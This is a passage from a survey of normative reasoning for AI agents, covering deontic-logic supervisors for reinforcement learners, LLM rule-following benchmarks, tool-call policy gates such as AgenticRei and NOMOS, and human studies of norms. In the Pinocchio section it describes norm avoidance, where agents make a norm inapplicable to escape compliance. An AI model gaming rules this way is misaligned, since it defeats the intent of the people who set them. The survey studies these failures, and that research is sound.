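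The remedy is to count the violations each action would cause. The program adds the action to the facts and counts the obligations that SPINdle can prove but whose fulfilment it cannot prove. Fighting leaves two obligations unmet, to be elsewhere and to negotiate, while handing over the goods leaves only the first. The agent now keeps the actions with the lowest expected punishment over the whole journey, narrows these to the ones with the fewest violations at the current step, and takes the one with the highest reward. With this change, the merchant handed over its goods.

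The new definition also corrects a fault in the original supervisor, which could use a counts-as rule only to pass a ban on to particular actions. This does not work for a duty that an agent can fulfil in several ways. If singing also counted as negotiating, the old supervisor would have derived both a duty to sing and a duty to hand over the goods. These would have conflicted, because the merchant can do only one thing at a time. Under the new definition, either action fulfils the duty to negotiate.

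On another map, the merchant learned to commit a violation deliberately by entering a dangerous area early, which spared it from entering two more later. The long-term punishment depends on how many steps involve a violation, regardless of how many norms each step breaks, so one step that breaks five norms is punished less than two steps that break one each. The number of norms broken matters only when two courses of action are otherwise tied.

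The methods differ as follows in the norms they can handle:

| Method | Exceptions and permissions | Contrary-to-duty obligations | Avoids violations in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic with weights | limited | not as duties that depend on a breach | yes, with a model of the environment |
| Supervisor with SPINdle or ASP | yes | yes | no |
| Norm-guided learning | yes | no | yes |
| Norm-guided learning with violation counting | yes | yes | yes |

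None of the versions based on SPINdle handles deadlines. Norm-guided learning with violation counting always puts the norms before the agent's task, and Neufeld lists balancing the two as future work.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

The methods so far assume a single agreed set of norms and exceptions. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), allows several parties to disagree about when a norm applies. Its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, treats the learning agent as Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and adds a judge as Jiminy Cricket.

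The judge contains a model of each party with an interest in the agent's behaviour. One of Alcaraz's examples is a norm against stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, but concedes that this does not cover off-duty taxis. The police argue that the exception also lapses if there is a parking space nearby or the road is fast. The judge builds a graph of the arguments that fit the current facts, showing which attack which. It accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects those they attack, and repeats until nothing changes. For a working taxi on a slow road with no parking space nearby, the exception stands and stopping is not a violation. If there is a space, the police's argument defeats the exception and the norm applies again. When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties decides between them.

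The judge checks the state the agent has reached, not the action it is about to take, and sends the agent a violation signal along with its ordinary reward. As in Neufeld's method, the agent learns separate predictions for the two. Alcaraz advises against merging them, because a large enough reward could then outweigh any violation. For tasks with a definite end, Alcaraz also recommends giving later violations the same weight as immediate ones. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, which understates a distant violation even when it is certain.

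Writing all these arguments by hand would be laborious, so a second component, ARIA, extracts the exceptions to a known norm from data about behaviour and presents them as the kind of graph the judge uses.

While developing the system, Alcaraz identified a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent makes a norm inapplicable to avoid complying with it. In the example above, an off-duty taxi could go back on duty just to be allowed to stop. The planning agent that avoided a building ban by not checking for earthquake shocks did something similar. Alcaraz considers Neufeld's norm-guided agent prone to this too, and doubts that careful drafting can prevent it, since conceptual flaws in software have often gone unnoticed. Any remedy is difficult because a taxi may also go back on duty for a good reason. Alcaraz's test cases therefore vary whether the agent itself or something else disables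 the norm, whether a fully compliant route exists, and whether the agent has another goal that would disable the norm anyway.

### From mazes to streets

The success rates in these experiments are weak evidence about other environments. Even two Pac-Man mazes gave different results, with the supervisor cutting wins by a third in one and not at all in the other. The failures are more informative because they follow from how the methods work, so a car with the same kind of supervisor or training could fail in the same ways.

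In the games, the supervisor received the exact position of each ghost. Neufeld and colleagues point out that in more complex applications, its conclusions would depend on how accurately the agent perceives its surroundings. For example, if a car mistook a cyclist for a shadow, it would send SPINdle a false fact, and SPINdle would return a valid proof, based on that fact, that the car is permitted to turn.

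Pac-Man also has at most five moves, so the program can test each one when none complies with the norms. A car has countless combinations of steering and speed, and someone would have to reduce them to a short list before a program could test them.

Speed may also be a problem. For the merchant, Neufeld calculated in advance the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions. This took about half a second and cut training time by more than 99 per cent. But each additional fact that can be true or false doubles the number of combinations. With 10 such facts there are 1,024 combinations for each action, and with 30 there are more than a billion.

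## Language models that must follow written rules, from 2020

Every system described so far needs someone to write its norms in a formal notation. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, have been able since about 2020 to carry out tasks described in ordinary language. Programmers turn one into an agent by letting it call software tools, such as a booking system. An airline can then paste its refund rules into the agent's instructions without first translating them into logic.

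The drawback is that a language model's inferences are not guaranteed to be valid. The model may overlook an exception or take a false step, and its answer will still read fluently. If SPINdle, the prover for defeasible logic, derives a duty, that duty follows from the rules it received.

### Finding and applying the right rule

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models apply written rules, using 6,232 tasks. Each task contains the text of the rules, the facts of a case and a question with a known answer. Of the tasks, 5,314 concern US state housing law, 376 federal tax, 300 airline baggage fees and 242 US immigration appeals. In 100 of the tax tasks the model calculates what somebody owes, and in the rest it decides whether a claim is correct, for example that Alice's exemption for 2015 is $4,000.

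A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and use a Prolog interpreter to compute the answer. The interpreter makes no inference errors, so a wrong answer means the program was wrong.

Dou and colleagues tested eleven models on 251 hard tasks. The best scores were:

| Hard tasks | Best direct answers | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
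| Tax owed (35) | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 45.8 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Tax claims (30) | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Baggage fees (80) | 47.0 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 95.5 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law (78) | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

The scores for tax owed and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores, which average how well a model identifies each of the two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common.

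Prolog helped most with baggage fees, but only when the prompt included sample programs. Without them, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 25.6. The comparison also puts Prolog at a disadvantage, because Dou and colleagues selected hard tasks by having three models solve every task in Prolog and keeping those with at least one failure. People then removed the unclear ones. This procedure tends to collect tasks whose official answer is wrong. The direct answers on housing law scored between 17 and 32, so low that either the models misread the statutes in the same way or some wrong official answers survived the review.

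Dou and colleagues also examined the Prolog tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed at every attempt. In housing law, more than 93 per cent of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was getting a fact wrong, such as a taxpayer's filing status, and in the baggage fee tasks it was arithmetic. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably improve their tax calculations.

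In *DAR*, a follow-up from June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues put the rules in a file that the model could search, instead of pasting the whole text into the prompt. They ran the models in several harnesses, programs that execute a model's commands and return the results. With Terminus-KIRA, one of these harnesses, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30 to 60 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36 to 54, and GPT-5.1's from 54 to 69. The score of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11.

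The best result on these calculations, 77 per cent (27 of 35 tasks), came from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, which does not fit Dou and colleagues' conclusion that harnesses help frontier models and harm open-source ones. Despite its size, the same model fell from 19 per cent to zero on baggage fees. Some of the losses also reflect slowness, since about a quarter of the open-source trials in this harness ran past the ten-minute limit.

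The two papers' scores are not comparable. Answering directly, without a harness, GPT-5.1 got 16 per cent of the hard tax calculations right in the April paper and 54 per cent in the June paper. These figures date from the first half of 2026 and probably understate what the best models can do now, because newer models have since replaced the leading ones in both papers.

DeonticBench mainly measures whether a model can find the relevant rule in a long text and apply it to the facts, which is the first job a normative agent has to do. It tests little that is specific to deontic logic, since Prolog has no operator for obligation and none of the five sets of tasks is aimed at duties that arise from a violation.

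### "Must", "may" and "should"

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the inferences of five models using short arguments about what is obligatory or permitted, along with arguments about what is certain or possible. Many of the patterns are the same in both areas. For example, "it is obligatory, so it is permitted" corresponds to "it is certain, so it is possible".

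GPT-4o, the best of the five models, correctly judged 84 per cent of the one-premise arguments about norms and 94 per cent of those about certainty. With one solved example of each pattern in the prompt, it scored 97 per cent on norms and 92 per cent on certainty. On two-premise arguments without examples, it scored 78 per cent on norms and 63 per cent on certainty. Norms are therefore not always harder for these models. GPT-4o also did better when arguments agreed with common sense, although this should not affect whether an inference is valid. It correctly judged 94 per cent of the one-premise arguments about norms that agreed with common sense, but 72 per cent of those that contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children".

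Most of the models did badly at inferring permission from obligation, although they tended to accept the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Some of these errors are doubtful. For example, GPT-4o did not infer from "people must look after their health" that they "can choose to" do so, and the benchmark counts this as a mistake. But "you can choose to" normally means that something is optional, which an obligatory act is not, so the model's answer is the better reading of the English.

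The results for "or" are more worrying. The models generally accepted the step from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan", as most people would. They also tended to accept the step from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance", which is valid in standard deontic logic (SDL). Together, the two steps imply that if anything is permitted, everything is, which is why logicians do not add the first one to SDL. An agent would have to combine the steps to reach that conclusion, and Ozeki and colleagues did not test whether models do so.

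All five models date from 2024 and are now old. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on the selection task, a classic puzzle from psychology. Take the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Four cards each describe one nurse, with one side saying whether blood was spilled and the other whether the nurse wore gloves. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to find out whether anyone broke the rule. The answer is "blood" and "no gloves", since only those nurses could have broken it.

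Half of the 160 problems used rules like this one. The other half used descriptive rules, for instance that every card with an odd number on its front has a capital letter on its back. Every model did better on the deontic rules, as people do:

| Model, without examples | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
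| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

The difference in results may come from the content of the rules rather than the word "must". The descriptive rules pair numbers with letters arbitrarily, while the deontic rules connect related things, such as blood and gloves. Testing a deontic rule about numbers and letters would help separate the two explanations.

The weaker models' mistakes showed matching bias, a tendency to pick cards that repeat the rule's words and to ignore "not". When a deontic rule forbade something, the card showing a possible violation repeated the rule's wording, and Llama 3.3 70B always picked it. When a rule required something, the card showed its absence, and the model picked it only 47.5 per cent of the time. A model with this bias would be poor at auditing duties to act, because people breach them by omission. gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3 models picked the violating card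 every time on the deontic rules.

A model has to recognise an obligation before it can reason about one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation and added phrases such as "must" and "ought to". GPT-4o classified 2 per cent of the original sentences as deontic and 98 per cent of the altered ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose from 1 to 86 per cent. The added words also affected people's judgements, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

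The bias persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was an obligation or whether it demanded compliance in all cases. The basic prompt had asked whether the sentence was deontic, and a sentence with "must" arguably is, in the grammatical sense. Some models also missed duties. In a set of sentences that do express duties, GPT-4o recognised only 6 per cent when words such as "must" were missing, although Llama 3.1 8B recognised 98 per cent. These models are as old as those in the 2025 study by Ozeki and colleagues. An agent with the same weakness could mistake a manual's advice that staff "should" smile for a strict duty, and miss the duty in "the pharmacist checks for allergies".

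### Duties and waivers outside the model

A formal engine can handle the inferences while the language model handles the conversation. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe such a prototype, AgenticRei, in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. AgenticRei intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent before it takes effect, and reduces it to the actor, the action and what the action affects. A separate engine, not the language model, checks this description against the policy and decides whether to permit the action. It denies any action that no rule permits.

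Common policy engines can do that much. AgenticRei's policy language, Rei, also has obligations, waivers and rules that rank other rules. Joshi and colleagues illustrate all of these with an agent that makes payments for a company. Its policy has four rules:

- The agent must not make a high-value payment on its own.
- It may make the payment if it presents an approval issued by the treasury authority that the policy names. Making the payment then obliges it to file a report with the US financial regulator FinCEN within 15 days.
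- If the recipient belongs to a class that the law exempts, the agent does not have to file the report.
- The permission outranks the prohibition, and the waiver outranks the duty to report.

The engine therefore distinguishes three cases:

| High-value payment | Verdict | Report |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | prohibited | none |
| Approval | permitted | due within 15 days |
| Approval, exempt recipient | permitted | waived |

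A plain allow/deny rule can separate the first case from the other two, but not the second from the third, because both payments go through and they differ in what the agent must do afterwards. A programmer could add a rule that blocks the next payment until the report is on file, but this replaces the duty with a new prohibition, which would have no effect if the agent had no more payments to make.

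In deontic logic, the waiver is a strong permission not to file. It needs an explicit rule because the duty to file would otherwise apply. The engine also handles counts-as rules through a hierarchy of categories. If the policy forbids agents from reading protected health information, and the hierarchy places genetic test results in that category, the ban covers those results without mentioning them.

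The engine can block a prohibited payment, but it can't make the agent file a report. Instead, it attaches the duty to report to the result of the payment, records the deadline and alerts someone if the deadline passes. It therefore regiments the prohibitions and leaves the obligations to enforcement. The policy doesn't say what the agent must do after missing the deadline.

Joshi and colleagues report that decisions take less than 10 milliseconds. They have not yet measured whether agents comply better with the system than without it, and the prototype only simulates checking that an approval is authentic. Someone must also write the policy in Rei.

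### Compiling a policy into checks on tool calls

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automate that step for a simpler kind of rule. NOMOS compiles a policy document into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call. It works in four passes:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It has to choose their conditions from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy". It does this five times, and a majority vote later removes the unstable candidates.
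3. A program checks whether each rule can work at all, and repairs or rejects it if not.
4. The surviving rules go into the gate, each with the sentence it came from.

A rule either forbids a call while a condition holds or blocks it until a condition holds. When the agent proposes a call, the gate evaluates the conditions using only tool results and what the user has said, not the agent's own claims. If the gate blocks the call, it names the clause so that the agent can try something else. The check takes microseconds and involves no language model.

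The third pass was necessary. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had structural defects, as did 7 of 53 for an online shop. The shop's policy says to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another candidate would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent looked up a flight's status. In a separate test without checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function.

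Yu and colleagues tested the final rules, 10 for the airline and 5 for the shop, on a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model that had the full policy in its instructions. To count violations, they used a separate set of rules written by hand:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke a rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
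| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop: changes that broke a rule | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. But the gate clearly increased the share of the airline's tasks that the agent completed in two, three or four repeated trials. The benchmark marks a task as failed if the agent wrongly cancels a booking, so blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance. With the older Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, violations fell from 86.9 to 7.1 per cent of changes, but the gate left only 28 changes to count.

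These results apply more to small models than to the strongest ones, which may break fewer rules without a gate. NOMOS's rules are much less expressive than Rei's. They can stop an agent from cancelling a ticket, but they cannot impose a duty, waive one or respond to a violation.

### Judgement where the rules run out

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. "Formal" here means official, since the document is written in ordinary prose. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI relies on the model itself to work out what the prose requires, including in cases its writers did not foresee.

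The case for this approach is that no list of rules covers every situation. A driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency needs an exception its programmers may not have written. A rule engine that forbids everything its rules don't permit will stop the taxi from speeding, whereas a model that understands why the speed limit exists could weigh the emergency against the danger to others.

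A second language model can also do the checking. Yu and colleagues built a version of an existing system in which this model reads the conversation and approves or rejects each change. The agent completed about as many airline tasks as with the gate, but the checker made 347 language model calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74 per cent longer. When they switched the checker to a locally run model, the share of tasks completed in all five trials fell to 16 per cent, compared with 32 per cent with the gate.

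The objection is that a model's judgement is hard to rely on in advance. The agent in the airline test was given the policy and still broke a rule in two thirds of its changes. A better model would presumably break fewer, but an airline can find out how many fewer only by testing, and it has to test again whenever it changes the model. With a gate, the airline can instead read the ten rules. AgenticRei also records which rule and which version of the policy applied to each decision, so an auditor can later see why a payment went through.

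The two approaches can be combined. The conditions for a payment, such as treasury approval, are mostly facts in a database, so a bank loses little by having an engine check them. The model can decide whether a customer's complaint deserves an apology. Under the Model Spec, by contrast, the model must both follow the fixed rules and make the judgements.

### From the text to the rule

The engine's input must still mean the same thing as the original text, and this translation is now the least reliable step. An engine applies a mistranslated rule as consistently as a correct one. In DeonticBench, many of the Prolog programs ran without errors but returned the wrong answer.

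People also make mistakes when they write formal rules. Joshi and colleagues print a payments policy whose only permission to pay requires the treasury's approval. The engine denies any action that no rule permits, so the agent could not pay even a $20 invoice without approval. The same permission also imposes a duty to report every approved payment, although the accompanying text limits that duty to payments above a threshold. Joshi and colleagues call writing policies an open problem because it takes expertise in both governance and logic. They suggest that a language model could draft the rules and a formal method could verify them.

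Formal checks find rules that cannot work, but not workable rules that misstate the policy. The airline's policy forbids modifying basic economy flights, which NOMOS turned into a ban on every use of the tool that updates a reservation's flights. But customers also need that tool to upgrade their cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows even in basic economy. The gate's rule passed every structural check and wrongly refused upgrades. The handwritten rules for counting violations contained the same mistake, so they counted permitted upgrades as violations. Excluding upgrades that broke no other rule would lower the violation rate without the gate from 66.3 to 63.5 per cent.

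Replaying old conversations can expose some of these errors. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time anyone should send one. When Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task without a gate, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. That refusal rate exceeded the 90 per cent threshold at which the replay raises an alarm, but the ban on upgrades stayed below it.

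Sometimes the text does not settle what the rule should be. The airline requires the agent to list the details of an action and obtain the customer's "yes" before changing a booking. It is unclear whether the agent has complied if it announces three changes and the customer says yes once. A programmer has to decide this before the gate can run, although airline staff may work for years without doing so. Yu and colleagues require a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" covers all the announced changes, the violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent.

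Some clauses can also end up without a rule. NOMOS produced candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve in the shop's. Of the 40 violations that the shop's gate let through, 21 fell under two clauses that had no compiled rule, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The gate does not warn about missing rules, so somebody has to compare its rules with the original document.

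## How far the formalisms match human norms

The airline's policy left open how many confirmations a customer must give. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this kind of gap in 1958 with a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general term has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of debatable ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules their open texture.

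### What counts as a vehicle

A better definition of "vehicle" would not close the gap. Hart's explanation is that legislators cannot foresee every situation, so they have not decided what they want in the ones they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park and was thinking of cars and buses. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to decide for the first time whether the quiet matters more than the child's fun. Lon Fuller replied in the same year that a rule's purpose matters even in the clearest cases. If residents wanted to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck would be a vehicle by any definition, but few people would think the legislators meant to keep it out.

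Formal rules can record such decisions once someone has made them. A counts-as rule can classify bicycles as vehicles, and a stronger defeasible rule can let in the memorial truck without changing the ban. Every later cyclist then gets the same answer, whereas several wardens might disagree.

Anticipating the decisions is harder. If an electric scooter arrives and no rule mentions scooters, the outcome depends on the program's default, which has nothing to do with quiet. A program that applies the ban only to things it can prove are vehicles lets the scooter in, while one that denies whatever no rule permits, like the AgenticRei engine, keeps it out. Defeasible logic partly remedies this by distinguishing between failing to prove that the scooter is a vehicle and proving that it is not one. A designer can then have the program call a warden when it can prove neither. This would not help with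 the truck, which the program can prove is a vehicle.

The rules could also include the ban's purpose, as in BOID*, where an agent does one thing in order to achieve another. If the ban is meant to keep the park quiet, it doesn't apply to a truck on a pedestal. But "quiet" is open-textured too. An ice cream van makes little noise except when it plays its jingle, and someone has to decide whether the jingle makes the park too noisy.

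### Beer drinkers and cheats

People do not always reason logically from a rule, even when its terms are clear. The puzzle about nurses and gloves is a version of Peter Wason's selection task from the 1960s. In the original, the cards read A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule was that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct cards to turn over to test the rule were A and 7. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students chose correctly, while 46 per cent chose A and 4.

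In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers in a bar, enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the under-age customer, according to the magazine Nautilus. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments. The correct pair of choices made up 19 per cent of answers for abstract rules, 29 per cent for everyday descriptive rules and 64 per cent for deontic rules. These percentages count only answers that fit four standard patterns, so the shares among all participants are lower.

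The advantage of realistic rules is not always so clear. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) used new problems and required people to choose exactly two cards. The participants did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15 per cent did, but only on realistic rules. Large language models, which also find realistic rules easier, generally outperformed the human participants.

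Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a schema for permissions from experience. One of its four rules is that an action must not be taken if its precondition is not met. In the drinking-age version of the Wason selection task, this rule draws attention to the under-age customer. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, which reviews 16 theories of the task, reports that training people on obligations improved their choices, but training them in formal logic did not.

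Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the ability is narrower. In their view, natural selection has equipped people to detect cheats, who deliberately take a benefit without meeting the condition for it, and a separate mechanism deals with precautions against danger. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) tested this using only conditional permissions. Some were rules of an imaginary tribe whose members must tie a red rock around an ankle before certain activities. Another gave places at a good school only to children from the town whose taxes support it.

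| Rule and situation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Wear the rock if you go out at night | 80% |
| Wear the rock if you stay at home at night | 52% |
| Wear the rock if you take out the garbage | 44% |
| The same, where the rock protects you from a danger | 72% |
| School places, handled by mothers who may cheat for their own children | 68% |
| School places, handled by absent-minded volunteers | 27% |

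Each figure comes from 25 to 34 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain. People did well when a violator stood to gain something or to get hurt, and worse otherwise. If they used a general schema for permissions, they would have done equally well on all six cases.

The last two rows may have a simpler explanation. A cheating mother makes only the kind of wrong assignment that the rule forbids, but an absent-minded volunteer may also send a local child to the bad school by mistake. A conscientious supervisor would want to catch that error too, so would turn over more cards than the rule requires.

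Other evidence also has more than one possible explanation. In *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013), Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys had people memorise a pattern of dots while they chose their cards. This worsened their choices on a descriptive rule but not on a rule about an exchange. An evolved mechanism would produce this result, but so might a well-practised habit of thinking about bargains. According to the review of the 16 theories, Sperber and colleagues found in 1995 that people choose correctly more often when a counterexample is easy to imagine and relevant to the task. An under-age drinker is both, so people's success with the bar rule may not require a special mechanism.

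### One "if" or several

The Wason selection task tests how people search for violations of a rule, and those who fail it can usually recognise a violation when they see one. Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Can a General Deontic Logic Capture the Facts of Human Moral Reasoning?*, describe a version with the rule that anyone who goes into Boston takes the subway. Even when they told participants beforehand that a trip to Boston by cab would break the rule, only about a quarter chose the right cards. A program that checks every case does not have this difficulty, so an engine does not need to imitate people's choice of cards.

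The experiments bear more on whether "if" means the same in a norm as elsewhere. Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, objected that the case for a cheater-detection mechanism assumes that deontic and descriptive conditionals have the same structure. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, complained that explanations of the task did not adequately account for what its key expressions mean to participants. On their view, participants given a descriptive rule must judge whether the rule is true, while those given a deontic rule judge only whether people comply with it.

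Input/output logic makes this distinction by treating norms as neither true nor false. Dyadic and defeasible deontic logics also make it, by giving norms their own conditional. SDL uses the material conditional for everything, and the original BOID writes beliefs and duties as the same kind of rule, so both fit the evidence less well.

A single type of conditional may still be too coarse to represent all norms. In an example from Cosmides and Tooby, a parent tells a teenage daughter to fill the tank if she borrows the car. The daughter can infer that if she fills the tank, she may borrow the car. The usual deontic logics do not allow this inference because it would be wrong for other norms. For example, a rule that anyone working with toxic gases must wear a mask does not permit everyone wearing a mask to work with them.

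Cosmides and Tooby suspect that "ought" means different things in bargains and in precautions, and they suggest a separate logic for each. *Can Evolutionary Psychology Assist Logicians?* discusses a reply by the philosopher Ron Mallon, who proposes that a general logic could leave out inferences specific to one domain without contradicting them. A programmer could then add the daughter's permission as a second rule, which is enough for an engine as long as somebody recognizes that the parent is offering a bargain.

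Psychologists have paid less attention to the inferences behind the deontic paradoxes, but they have studied the step from "you may have ice cream or cake" to "you may have cake", which is invalid in SDL. Emmanuel Chemla and Lewis Bott reported in 2014 that people draw this inference without the delay typical of conversational inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". The freedom to choose either option may therefore be part of the sentence's meaning, whereas defenders of SDL usually treat it as something listeners infer beyond that meaning.

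*Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* reports that people who had inferred from the facts what someone ought to do revised their judgement when new information undercut the inference. Defeasible rules behave the same way. Neither experiment tested what people would conclude about Jones and his neighbours.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

These formalisms all start from a set of rules, but many human norms are unwritten. In some cities, people on escalators stand on the right and walk on the left, though few have read a rule about it. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) explains such norms through shared expectations. On this account, a social norm exists in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it when they believe two things: that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow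 it too and may punish them if they do not. If people stop believing that others comply, the practice can collapse without any rule being repealed, but an agent with "stand on the right" in its code would keep doing so.

A programmer could put the expectations into the rule's condition, so that the agent must stand on the right if most people do and expect it to do the same. The agent would then have to find out whether the condition holds and, in an unfamiliar city, what the rule is.

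Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that discover rules by watching others in a simulated orchard. The agents gain reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. A learner assumes that all the others share one set of norms and follow it while pursuing their own interests. It considers 68 possible norms. One forbids taking apples from another agent's land, and another obliges agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. As it watches, the learner updates the probability of each norm separately using Bayes' rule:

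P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm).

Here | means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". If an agent repeatedly detours around apples on somebody else's land, a ban on taking them becomes more probable, because the detours would be odd without one.

In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn without a model of the environment needed millions. Groups with the five norms earned more reward than groups without them, and fewer of their apple fields dried out.

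The learner inferred norms that did not exist and missed some that did. By the end, it had identified an average of 83 per cent of the real norms with at least 95 per cent confidence, but only 32 per cent of the norms it held with that confidence were real. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, because regular cleaning meant that it never saw them do so. It also often inferred that the farmer had no duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, which made the duty hard to fulfil.

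Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also let agents die and replaced them with newcomers who knew no norms. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. Newcomers had few agents in their own role to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also chose at random which norms to follow, so they sometimes gave up a duty halfway. In a third experiment, agents who started without any shared norms settled on a common set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

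A norm can have exact formal content even if nobody has written it down. But the researchers had to supply the list of possible norms, and an agent cannot learn a norm that is not on it.

The model covers only half of Bicchieri's account. Its agents estimate what others do, but not what others think they ought to do, and they comply because their designers built in a penalty for violations. A learner that sees only behaviour can easily mistake a regularity for a norm, as it did with the dirty river. Disapproval would help it tell the two apart, since nobody would have objected if an agent had moved. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions to the model, both as evidence that a norm exists and as a reason to comply with it.

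### Whose norms the agent follows

An agent that learns from its neighbours picks up their bad norms along with the good ones. If a programmer writes the rules instead, the programmer is the agent's real moral source, as Broersen says of BOID. In Broersen's view, a rule such as "help your neighbours" cannot be a true moral source, because somebody would have to write a similar rule for every situation. Broersen thinks that learning the rules from examples leads to moral relativism, and suggests adding a component with general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance. But these terms are at least as open-textured as "vehicle", so somebody would still have to decide, for example, what a proportionate response to a missed payment is.

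The choice of logic may also bring in a moral theory. Broersen classes deontic stit logic and dynamic deontic logic as consequentialist (acts are evaluated by their results) and input/output logic as rule consequentialist (acts are evaluated by rules, and the rules by their results). The consequentialist label suits stit logic, which ranks histories by value. The rule consequentialist label is more doubtful, because an input/output code can ban lying whether or not the ban has good results.

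People also take most of their norms from others, and a driver who learned the traffic rules from a handbook is still bound by them. People can, however, come to think that a rule they grew up with is unjust. A BOID agent can break a rule because it ranks something else higher, but it cannot conclude that the rule itself is wrong.

An agent can have more than one moral source. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that holds a separate set of norms for each of the agent's stakeholders, such as its manufacturer, users and legal authorities. Suppose a care robot finds that its patient has stopped taking a heart medicine. The patient's norms require the robot to keep medical matters private unless there is a danger to life, while the family's norms require it to report missed doses.

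The advisor first checks whether the parties' arguments, taken together, settle the question. If they do not, it pools the parties' norms so it can build arguments that no party could make alone. For example, the manufacturer's norms might include a rule that missing this medicine counts as a danger to life. The patient's own exception would then apply, and the robot should tell the family. If pooling also fails, the advisor ranks the parties by rules that depend on the situation.

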